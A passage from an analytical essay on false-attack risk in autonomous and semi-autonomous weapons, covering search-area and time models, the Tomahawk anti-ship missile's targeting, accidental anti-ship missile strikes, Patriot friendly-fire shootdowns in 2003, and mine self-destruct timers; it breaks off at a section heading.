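Both sets of results probably overstate how well the method works. Dunkel decided each classification by an independent random draw that took no account of viewing angle, and he assumed perfect communications and objects that never moved. But whatever fooled the first munition may also fool the next. Jacques gives an example with three types of harmless object, which the software mistakes for targets 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, for an average of 10 per cent. If one munition has mistaken an object for a target, the chance that a second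 will do the same rises to 14.5 per cent, because the object is more likely to be of the type that is most often misclassified. Two looks would then let through 1.45 per cent of harmless objects, instead of the 1 per cent expected if the errors were independent. If one harmless object in ten were a perfect look-alike and the rest resembled nothing in the library, the average error would still be 10 per cent, but a second look by the same software would catch none of the mistakes. A person watching over a data link also provides a second look, and probably makes different mistakes from the software, provided that the picture is good enough to judge by.

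### When duration matters apart from area

In the models, a slow munition with a long flight and a fast one with a short flight are equally likely to make a false attack if they search the same ground equally well. This is because the models assume that the munition passes over each spot once, which Rosario states explicitly, and that nothing on the ground moves. Kish names moving targets as a problem researchers would eventually have to address. Without these assumptions, a longer flight adds risk even if the search area stays the same. The cases below are our extension of the formula, not results from the Institute.

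If a munition covers the same ground twice and classifies every object independently on each pass, the second pass is as risky as new ground, and the chance of a false attack among 25 false targets rises from 0.47 to 0.72. If it always classifies the same object the same way, the chance stays at 0.47. A real weapon would fall between the two, because the angle and light change between passes, and an object that looked harmless from the north may look like a launcher from the east.

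Objects can also come to the weapon. If it watches a fixed area that holds 25 false targets at the start, and ten more arrive every hour, it will have seen 125 after ten hours. The expected number of wrong declarations is *q* multiplied by that total. With the same *q* of 0.0254, the chance of at least one false attack is about 96 per cent, although the weapon has searched no new ground. A tighter boundary would help only by keeping out some of the arriving objects, whereas a time limit directly limits how many the weapon sees.

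A persistent patrol combines both effects. It returns to the same ground as traffic there changes, and the longer it continues, the more likely the real target has left, in which case the higher figures in the last column of the earlier table apply. The area of uncertainty also keeps growing, which matters a great deal for weapons aimed at ships.

Extra time is not always harmful. Kish points out that a vehicle that covers ground more slowly gets better performance from its sensor but searches less ground in the time available. Ten extra minutes would add to *A* if the vehicle spent them crossing new villages, but could reduce *q* if it spent them looking harder at the same objects.

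### How the assumptions change the result

Jacques compared his formulas with a computer simulation, and the two agreed to within about 6 per cent in all eight cases. The agreement confirms the algebra but not the assumptions, because the simulation shared most of them.

The density of false targets is the most doubtful input. Kish and colleagues write that every relevant parameter comes from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's "order of battle", a list of military units and their equipment. Such a list would not include tractors, buses or fuel lorries. Targets that hide also tend to hide among things that resemble them, so the density where a weapon searches may be well above the regional average. Omitting civilian vehicles or using the regional average would therefore make the estimated risk too low. Since *q*, *a* and *A* enter the formula only as a product,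 underestimating the density by half produces the same error as unknowingly doubling the area.

If the average density is right but false targets are unevenly spread, the formula overstates the risk for the average mission and understates it for people who live in crowded areas. Suppose half of all search areas contain no false targets and the other half contain an expected 50. The average is still 25, for which the formula gives a 0.47 chance of a false attack. The actual chance is zero in one half and 0.72 in the other, or 0.36 overall.

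The same reasoning applies when errors are not independent. For example, mistakes about a farm vehicle that resembles a launcher will cluster in districts where farmers own that model. For a given average error rate, a single munition is then somewhat less likely to make a false attack than the formula predicts, but the false attacks are concentrated in those districts. Eight munitions sent into eight crowded areas like the one above would make nearly six false attacks in total if no real targets were present. It would be worse if the tests used to estimate *q* had never included that vehicle, because *q* and every result calculated from it would then be too low.

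Sensor performance will also vary, since Kish and colleagues note that *c* depends on the weapon's speed, height and viewing angle. If poor conditions halved *c* to 50 while the software still recognised 0.723 of real targets, *q* would almost double and the chance of a false attack with no target present would rise from 0.47 to 0.71. Rain or camouflage might instead make all objects, real or false, harder to match, which would reduce both false and correct attacks. The outcome depends on the sensor and the threshold, and the models take it as an input. The inputs varied widely. Dunkel assumed a one-in-five error for each false target, about eight times the figure in the worked example, so the percentages should not be taken as forecasts for a real weapon.

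## Anti-ship missiles and the ageing of target information

In the Air Force models, nothing on the ground moves, but a warship can travel at 30 knots (about 56 kilometres an hour) in almost any direction. It may also be hundreds of kilometres from the crew trying to sink it. By the time the missile arrives, the target has probably left the position in the report that prompted the launch.

The US Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile built to attack Soviet warships. The Navy's existing anti-ship missile, Harpoon, had a range of about 60 nautical miles. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, put TASM's range at about 250 nautical miles. No sensor on the launching ship could find and identify a target that far away, so the crew had to rely on reports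 from elsewhere.

### How TASM looked for its target

A crew fired TASM along a bearing towards the target's estimated position. Work writes that if the missile reached that position without detecting a ship, it began a radar search pattern covering the area the target could have reached at maximum speed since launch. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles, describes a snaking search that began short of the expected position. The entry gives a speed of 880 kilometres an hour and a range of 460 kilometres, so a flight to full range took about 31 minutes.

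The missile found ships with an active radar, adapted from Harpoon's, that sent out pulses and detected the echoes, and a passive receiver that picked up the target's own radar. *Tomahawk Part 2*, an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, explains that the Navy wanted the receiver because a missile that attacked the first ship it detected might hit the wrong ship in an enemy group or one with no part in the war. If the missile attacked only when it detected the radar signals of a particular type of warship, it should avoid most merchant ships.

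However, this only works if the target is transmitting. If a captain switches off the ship's radars, the receiver has no signal to identify, and an active radar can detect a ship without establishing whose it is. Naval Gazing notes that ships tend to turn their radars on when they detect incoming missiles, which would have given the receiver a signal. It also mentions reports that the receiver recognised only a height-finding radar carried by the Soviet *Moskva* class of helicopter carriers, of which two were built. If the reports are right, the receiver would have been almost useless for identifying other Soviet ships.

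### How the area of uncertainty grows

Suppose a patrol aircraft fixes a ship's position exactly and then loses sight of it. If the ship's top speed is *v* and the delay since the sighting is *t*, the ship can be no further than *vt* from where the aircraft saw it. It may have gone in any direction, and it may have gone slowly or doubled back, so every point within that distance is possible. The area of uncertainty is therefore a circle of radius *vt*:

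**Area = π × (target speed × delay)²**

The delay runs from the last sighting until the missile arrives. It includes the time people take to pass on the report and plan the attack, as well as the missile's flight time.

The table applies the formula to a ship with a top speed of 30 knots and assumes an invented density of one neutral ship per 1,000 square nautical miles. The last column is 1 − exp(−density × area), the chance that at least one neutral ship is inside the circle if neutral ships are scattered at random.

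| Delay | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Neutral ships expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 | 177 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 1 hour | 30 | 2,827 | 2.83 | 94% |
| 2 hours | 60 | 11,310 | 11.31 | over 99% |

These are the chances that a neutral ship is present, not that the missile attacks it. The missile would attack the neutral ship only if the ship came within the seeker's view before the missile found its real target, and the seeker accepted it. If the seeker accepted one neutral ship in ten, and the missile searched the whole circle without finding its target, the false-attack formula would give a risk of about 7 per cent after half an hour and 25 per cent after an hour. The risk would be lower if the missile might find its real target first.

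The circle is also a worst case. A ship on a steady course is more likely to be ahead of its last known position than behind it, and Naval Gazing reports that the Navy's tracking system projected ships forward using their estimated course and speed. If planners know the heading to within 30 degrees either way, the ship must be within one sixth of the circle. After an hour, the chance that this sector contains a neutral ship is 38 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the full circle.

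An error in the original sighting enlarges the area where the target could be. If the reported position could be wrong by 5 nautical miles, the radius after an hour is 35 nautical miles instead of 30, and the area is about a third larger. The assumption that neutral ships are evenly scattered is also unrealistic, because merchant ships follow shipping lanes and bunch together in straits. A density that is reasonable for the open Pacific would be far too low near a busy port.

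Longer range makes the problem worse because the missile spends more time in the air. A Navy spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that Harpoon had a nominal range of 65 miles and flew at 684 miles an hour, so a flight to full range would take less than six minutes. Even if the crew launched at the moment of the sighting, a 30-knot target would have an area of uncertainty of about 25 square nautical miles when a Harpoon arrived at full range. For TASM the area would be about 770 square nautical miles, thirty times as large. If the sighting was already an hour old at launch, the area would be about 3,400 square nautical miles for Harpoon and 6,600 for TASM, only twice as large, because with old reports most of the uncertainty exists before launch.

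### The attempt to get fresher reports

The Navy therefore tried to speed up the reports. *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* (Hatch, Luber and Walker, 1992) describes widespread concern over whether the Navy could target the missile at all. The Navy already had a prototype system that combined ship positions from many sources. In exercises called Outlaw Shark, Navy staff and the laboratory used that system to simulate TASM launches in the Mediterranean, with a ground station in Naples, a surface ship and a submarine. Hatch and colleagues write that the exercises showed such targeting was feasible.

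The laboratory also wrote a manual for the crews that explained targeting in terms of how accurate and recent the sensor reports were and how well the missile could navigate. It set out the search patterns for the first time. The control systems the Navy later installed on ships and submarines selected a suitable pattern and calculated the probability of success before launch.

According to Naval Gazing, the delay in getting sensor data to the crew fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour in the finished system. By the formula, cutting a three-hour delay to one hour reduces the area of uncertainty from about 25,400 square nautical miles to 2,800. The combined picture also showed merchant ships, so planners could choose a route where the missile was less likely to encounter them.

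GAO was less confident, reporting in February 1981 that the Navy's own evaluation of tests and fleet exercises in 1978 had found serious limits in its ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon. Ship identification was one of the two weakest parts. GAO also objected that the tests lacked specific criteria for success, took place in a structured setting and produced results that depended heavily on the scenario. GAO's assessment probably deserves more weight for that period because Hatch and colleagues were writing about their own laboratory's work, although GAO acknowledged that the Navy was making improvements.

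Naval Gazing reports a 1980s simulation in which 139 of the missiles were fired. Of these, 17 hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships and the other 61 presumably hit nothing. The 8 that hit neutral ships were about 6 per cent of the missiles fired and about 10 per cent of those that hit anything.

The blog's author credits most of the targeting details to Norman Friedman's book *Network-Centric Warfare*. The account does not give the number of neutral ships in the simulated sea or the age of the target reports. Both would strongly affect the result, so the figures are a rough indication at best.

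The risk from a whole attack would have been higher, because the Navy was developing tactics for firing several missiles at once. At the simulated rate, eight missiles would have had a nearly 40 per cent chance of hitting at least one neutral ship if their errors were independent. The errors probably would not have been independent, because missiles fired on the same old report would search much the same water. Some salvos would therefore hit several wrong ships and others none.

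### Why the Navy withdrew it

TASM entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a 2016 U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk. The Navy retired it in the early 1990s without having fired one in combat.

The same history gives two reasons for TASM's short service life. The fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and because the missile was subsonic, a fast ship could travel a significant distance before it arrived. Both reasons concern the ageing of target information, but neither implies a fear of hitting neutral ships. Poor identification can also cause a missile to find nothing or hit a less valuable enemy ship, and in the simulation these outcomes were far more common than neutral hits. Naval Gazing says the dissatisfaction with TASM arose because it fell far short of the Navy's goal of having 90 per cent of missiles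 hit the original target.

The Navy also had reasons to give up TASM that had nothing to do with wrong targets. Before production began, GAO pointed out that nobody had officially approved the mission need for the missile, that the threat was relatively low and that the Navy had cut the number it planned to buy. GAO put the programme's cost at about $4.4 million per missile, compared with $886,000 for Harpoon. The end of the Cold War then removed the prospect of a battle against the Soviet fleet. The Navy converted its TASMs into land-attack missiles, the kind it had used in large numbers against Iraq in 1991. The area of uncertainty around a fixed target such as a building does not grow while the missile is in flight.

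The loss of TASM's main opponent was probably decisive in its retirement, and the targeting problem made it an easy weapon to give up. Work claims that leaders gave up LOCAAS for fear of unintended engagements, but he does not claim this about TASM. The Navy kept TASM in service for about a decade even though a half-hour delay gave it an area of uncertainty of about 2,400 square kilometres, fifteen times the largest kill box that Work gives for LOCAAS. This may be partly because the open sea is much emptier than inhabited land. At the density in the table, an area of that size would contain less than one neutral ship on average.

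The tracking system remained in use longer than the missile. During the Gulf War, the coalition enforcing the blockade of Iraq used it to direct ships and aircraft towards suspicious vessels. Sending them to the wrong vessel usually led to an unnecessary inspection, because a boarding party looked at the ship before anyone decided what to do with it.

Later Tomahawks dealt with the delay by receiving new information in flight. The Soviet navy had long used aircraft to send updates to its missiles, but Naval Gazing writes that American submarine doctrine's emphasis on stealth ruled this out for TASM. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) describes two tests that January. In the first, a surveillance aircraft sent target information to a control centre in California, which updated a Tomahawk after launch, and the missile hit a moving ship.

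If the last update arrives two minutes before the missile does, a 30-knot ship can move only one nautical mile in that time. The area of uncertainty is then about 3 square nautical miles, and the chance that it contains a neutral ship is about 0.3 per cent at the density used above. An update makes the position more recent, but somebody must still have identified the right ship. The update also depends on a radio link, which brings back the vulnerability that complicated LOCAAS. In its report for 2021, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, listed a new anti-ship version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, as in development.

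### Three ships hit by mistake

TASM was never fired in combat, so these calculations cannot be checked against a wartime record. Other anti-ship missiles have struck the wrong vessel during exercises. The three cases below are well documented, although in two of them the public account comes from the days after the accident, before investigators had finished. The cases are evidence of what happens when the wrong ship comes into a seeker's view, but none is a clear example of a missile searching a large area on an old report.

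On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 from the American carrier *Constellation* fired an unarmed Harpoon missile at an old hulk in the Navy's Pacific Missile Range, off Hawaii. According to the Navy, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the missile's guidance system locked onto the Indian freighter *Jag Vivek* instead. The impact killed a 36-year-old crewman. The newspaper places the freighter about 80 miles north-northwest of Kauai. Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988) gives 200 miles northwest of Honolulu, roughly the same area. Neither report gives the distance from the aircraft to the freighter.

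The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean with a notice to mariners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*. But the freighter's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said he had followed a course the Navy gave him and had been told 40 minutes before the impact that he was out of danger. The newspaper reported that the Navy could not confirm this and was still investigating. Even a correct all-clear could have been out of date by the time the pilot fired, because the ship would have covered 10 nautical miles in those 40 minutes at 15 knots, an assumed but ordinary speed for a freighter.

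The *Jag Vivek* accident involved both a launch error and a seeker error. The Navy said the missile had been "fired close enough to the path of the merchant vessel" to home on it, so somebody authorised a shot without making sure the area was clear. Harpoon switches on its radar near the target's expected position and searches for something to lock onto, and in this case it locked onto the wrong ship. A smaller search area, with the radar switched on later or scanning a narrower strip, would have prevented the accident if the freighter was outside it, but the published reports do not say how far apart the two ships were. The whole flight lasted a few minutes, so a shorter active time would have helped only by delaying the search and thereby reducing the area covered. Better target recognition could also have saved the crewman, but a receiver like TASM's would not have identified the hulk,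 which presumably had no working radar.

On the morning of 1 July 2016, a petty officer on a corvette docked at the Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, mistakenly launched a Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile during what was supposed to be a simulated test. About two minutes later it hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, the *Hsiang Li Sheng*, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring three crewmen (Central News Agency, 2016). *Fisherman killed in missile mishap* (Pan, 2016) reports that the missile passed through the boat without exploding and sank about 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) from the launch site. Baird Maritime's *Rogue Taiwanese missile sparks speculation* gives a distance of only 40 kilometres, but at the speed it reports, Mach 2, the missile would have travelled about 80 kilometres in two minutes, which fits the longer distance better.

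The navy said on the day of the accident that the petty officer had acted without following procedures and with no superior present, while the missile was in the wrong launch mode. In a report that August, the defence ministry also blamed failure to follow protocol and poor supervision, according to Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016). A court later convicted the petty officer, his supervisor and the ship's weapons officer of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to between 14 months and two years, Liberty Times Net reported.

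These findings explain the launch but not why the missile hit that particular boat. Baird Maritime describes the Hsiung Feng III as an active-homing missile, and a direct hit on a 60-ton trawler 74 kilometres away would be very unlikely if the seeker had played no part. Nobody had chosen a target, so it would be odd to say that the seeker picked the wrong one. Confining the missile to an exercise area might have spared the boat, but only if that limit had already been set when the petty officer fired it by accident. A timer would have had to stop the missile in under two minutes, which would also have prevented it from reaching most of the ships it was built to attack. Recognition software that rejected small vessels might have worked, but it would also have ignored small missile boats. Proper supervision on the corvette would have prevented the launch without any of these drawbacks.

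A command to abort might also have helped. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) counts the time people need to notice an error as part of the risk. At Zuoying that time should have been short, because no live missile was supposed to leave the ship. In the other two accidents the crews meant to fire, so they would first have had to notice that the missile was heading for the wrong vessel.

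The deadliest of the three accidents happened on 10 May 2020, when the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* fired a missile during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman and hit the *Konarak*, an Iranian naval support ship that had been putting out practice targets. The armed forces said that 19 crewmen died and 15 were injured, according to The Jakarta Post's *19 dead as Iran warship hit by friendly fire in tense Gulf* (2020). State television said that the *Konarak* had taken a target to its position and had not moved far enough away from it. Fassihi's *Iranian Friendly Fire Kills 19 in 2nd Missile Accident of Year* (2020) gives the same explanation and reports that the navy was investigating. The reports do not give the distance between the two ships, or between the *Konarak* and the target.

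If state television was right, the mistake was firing before the support ship, the *Konarak*, had moved clear. Iranian officials did not publicly describe a seeker error. Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020) reports that the missile, a Noor, locked onto the *Konarak* instead of the target, which is plausible for a homing missile but less authoritative than the statement about distance. A smaller search area would have helped only if its edge fell between the ship and the target, and the closer they were, the more precisely the crew would have had to place it. A shorter active time would have made little difference, because the *Konarak* was already beside the target. Better recognition software might have prevented the hit if it could distinguish a warship from a practice target. But a missile designed to sink warships would normally select the warship,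 so the crew would have had to reverse that priority for the exercise. It would have been simpler to wait until the *Konarak* reported that it was clear and check its position before firing.

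## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: a weapon on watch for weeks

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can endanger friendly aircraft for as long as its crew keeps it switched on, whereas an anti-ship missile can hit the wrong vessel only during its minutes of flight. A Patriot battery, made up of a radar, a control station and launchers, may move forward with the army, but between moves it covers the same stretch of sky. The risk accumulates because friendly aircraft keep flying through that area. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries operated this way for about a month and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

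The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. Their orders therefore limited them by target type, and neither aircraft was a permitted type. According to the best-supported accounts, Patriot misclassified the aircraft as a missile both times.

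### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had started its descent and was just below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence named them in *Operations in Iraq* (2003).

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent the query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

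The software's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may lose its radar, and the Army had trained its crews to fire early.

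IFF failed in both its encrypted and unencrypted modes. The battery's equipment for sending the encrypted query was working, but investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The inquiry concluded that the missing code made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from replying to either query.

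The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They therefore had no access to the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

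### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot, who had mistaken the battery for an enemy one, fired a HARM anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth as writing that "more than a few" allied crews had to manoeuvre hard or radio for help after a Patriot radar locked onto them. Although a lock is not a decision to fire, the two shootdowns evidently understate how often Patriot endangered friendly aircraft.

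On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 was returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies US military operations, an early warning aircraft was tracking White's jet and reporting it as friendly. Patriot was also tracking the jet, but listed it as unknown and did not match its track with the friendly one. The software then classified the jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area Patriot was defending. An operator ordered the firing units into operating mode, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically.

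The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Their agreement made the operators "increasingly confident". Shared errors made a second look harmful here, rather than just less useful as in the Air Force models, because the operators treated the second battery's report as confirmation.

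In Scharre's account, by contrast, the missile track was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the Patriot missile may have locked onto White's jet because it happened to be nearby. Central Command, CNA and the Army's own researchers all concluded that the system misclassified the jet itself, so that explanation has more support. The Defense Science Board cautioned, however, that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

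Scharre adds that after the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept Patriot systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. This limited when a battery could fire, since somebody first had to switch it to ready. The safeguard failed because the false alarm prompted that switch. According to Scharre, the operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in an automatic mode and would fire once it was ready.

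### A small error rate over 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in 30 days, and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties.

The table applies the false-attack formula to Patriot, with sorties in place of false targets. It assumes a constant rate of one in 20,000 and an even flow of flights.

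| Time on watch | Friendly sorties | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,367 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 week | 9,567 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 30 days | 41,000 | 2.05 | 87% |
| 60 days | 82,000 | 4.10 | 98% |

A commander who looked only at the first day would have thought the system fairly safe. Reducing the chance of any shootdown in 30 days to 5 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 800,000 sorties, forty times lower.

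Two events allow only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. Sorties are also a rough measure of exposure, because some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others crossed the coverage of several. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every sortie had passed each of the 60 fire units once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings, and two errors would mean one in every 1.2 million. The errors were also not independent, because a broken transponder stays broken for the whole flight and a battery without the right codes lacks them for every aircraft it detects.

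The same two shootdowns look much worse as a share of Patriot's engagements. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, a rate he calls unacceptable. The share was high because there were few real targets. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The Defense Science Board made a similar point, that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies with many friendly aircraft.

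Switching the batteries off for half the month would have halved the expected number of shootdowns, but an Iraqi missile could have come at any hour. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Limiting the area was a better trade-off. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors through which aircraft could return to base, and CNA lists the decision not to set them up among the causes of White's death. Theodore Postol, a physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* for a stricter limit on targets, because the Iraqi air force was grounded and there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. He was right about the threat, but a rule against firing at aeroplanes does not help when the software mistakes one for a missile.

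### How much damage before somebody intervenes

Scharre argues that risk includes both the chance of an error and what he calls damage potential, the harm a system could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the weapon's power, speed, reach and ammunition, and on how long the person takes to notice the failure and act.

Scharre compares HARM, the missile the F-16 pilot fired, with a drone that could carry several missiles with the same seeker and choose its own targets. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, and a person decides on each launch. If its seeker mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the operator can stop firing. The drone could keep firing, and so could every other drone with the same software. Scharre writes that people tend to be "idiosyncratic", and that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at once.

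Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 60 weapons has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more weapons fail together is almost zero. If they all come from one shared flaw, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 60 fail. The average number of failures is 0.6 a day in both cases, so the average error rate does not show how likely it is that many weapons will fail at once.

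Scharre argues that human supervision limits the damage after a first error, not that it will always prevent that error. Patriot is a useful test of this because people were supervising it. He notes that the battery that shot down the Tornado needed human approval for each engagement, which is a stronger check than a veto. The operator gave approval, so the classification software, the IFF system and the human check all failed together. The record partly supports Scharre. No Patriot crew shot down a series of aircraft, and commanders could put the whole force on standby, but another crew shot down the F/A-18 ten days later.

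His point about human variety is less convincing. Hawley reports that Patriot's organisational culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", that training consisted largely of rote drills, and that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. If soldiers are trained to accept the software's output, those in every battery will tend to repeat its errors. Supervisors provide an independent check only if they have other information and the time and training to use it.

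Hawley places much of the blame on the earlier handling of test results. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and operator training did not cover the warnings. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the 2003 shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software.

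### People misidentify targets too

A defender of automation can reply that people without such software also attack the wrong targets. The Afghan analysis that Work cites attributed about half of US-caused civilian casualties to misidentification, and CNA's paper also describes this analysis and gives examples. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province who had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures digging on a ridge, one apparently with a weapon slung over the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four.

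Friendly fire accounted for 19 of the 109 US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003, or 17 per cent. The worst case was at Nasiriyah on 23 March, the day the Tornado was lost. A-10 pilots, wrongly told that no friendly forces were north of a bridge, made at least eight attacks on a company of Marines over about 20 minutes. At least ten Marines died, more than three times as many people as Patriot killed by mistake in the whole campaign. Humans controlled these attacks, but they were slow to correct the mistake because they all had the same wrong information.

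These cases show that a person's decision to fire is not a reliable safeguard. But the Afghan figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate per decision, so it cannot be compared with Patriot's one in 20,000. CNA recommends that governments compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. That would be the right test if both kinds had faced similar targets and conditions.

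CNA's main proposal, which it calls a safety net, is to spread safeguards across the whole targeting process, from planning and intelligence to testing and policy, so that less depends on the final decision to fire. The evidence comes mostly from Afghanistan, where from 2009 commanders studied normal civilian activity before an operation and placed troops where they were less likely to need heavy weapons. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA also cites a study that found the rate of civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft, despite the drones' high-resolution cameras. The study attributed the difference to complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing rather than to the aircraft.

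This approach reveals several missed opportunities in the F/A-18 case besides the return corridors. Planners could have positioned the batteries differently. The crew of the early warning aircraft could have worked with the Patriot operators on a shared picture of the sky, and the operators could have checked with a headquarters that knew more. Most of these steps come before the alarm, which is a great advantage when the crew has only a minute to respond. They can still fail without anyone noticing. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not follow it because they did not know their IFF was broken.

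### What changed after 2003

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios that connected battalions with higher headquarters, and software better at classifying objects and matching tracks from different sensors. Hawley describes a further software release meant to correct many of the faults the war exposed. He and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over firing, and the Board also wanted training to include confusing situations and surprises. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

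Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the two shootdowns, in both the system and its training. It is hard to show how far the error rate fell. At the old rate of one in 20,000, a later operation with 5,000 friendly sorties would have had a 78 per cent chance of passing without a shootdown. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen would take about 60,000 sorties without a shootdown. Simulation can supply some of the encounters needed, and DOT&E wrote in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

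Air defences still put friendly aircraft at risk. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which uses a different air defence system, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook the jet for a Houthi missile. Both aviators ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a near miss on another aircraft and attributes both events to many problems, some systemic. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that Navy officials judged the shootdown preventable, although the ship's carrier group was under threat from missiles and drones during its nine-month deployment.

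## Mines and sensor-fuzed munitions: built-in limits on time and area

Commanders could put the Patriot force on standby after it shot down a friendly aircraft, but an ordinary land mine has no crew to receive such an order. Once armed, it can explode years later under whoever comes along. By then the army that laid it may have left, and the people using the road may be mostly farmers.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons excludes mines, which have their own treaty rules. Mines are still useful to compare with searching weapons because most do very little to recognize targets. An antitank mine with a pressure fuze will explode under any vehicle heavy enough, so the error probability *q* in the Air Force models is close to one, and nearly all the protection has to come from limits on place and time. Engineers have built timers into American mines for decades, so there is a record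 of how well such limits work.

Suppose civilian lorries drive over a mine on a country track at random times, on average once a week. The chance that at least one lorry reaches the mine while it is active is about 2 per cent if it stays active for 4 hours, 25 per cent for 48 hours and 88 per cent for 15 days. The traffic rate is invented, but the three periods are the usual settings on American self-destructing mines, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), which examined the use of US mines in the 1991 Gulf War.

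### How the timers work

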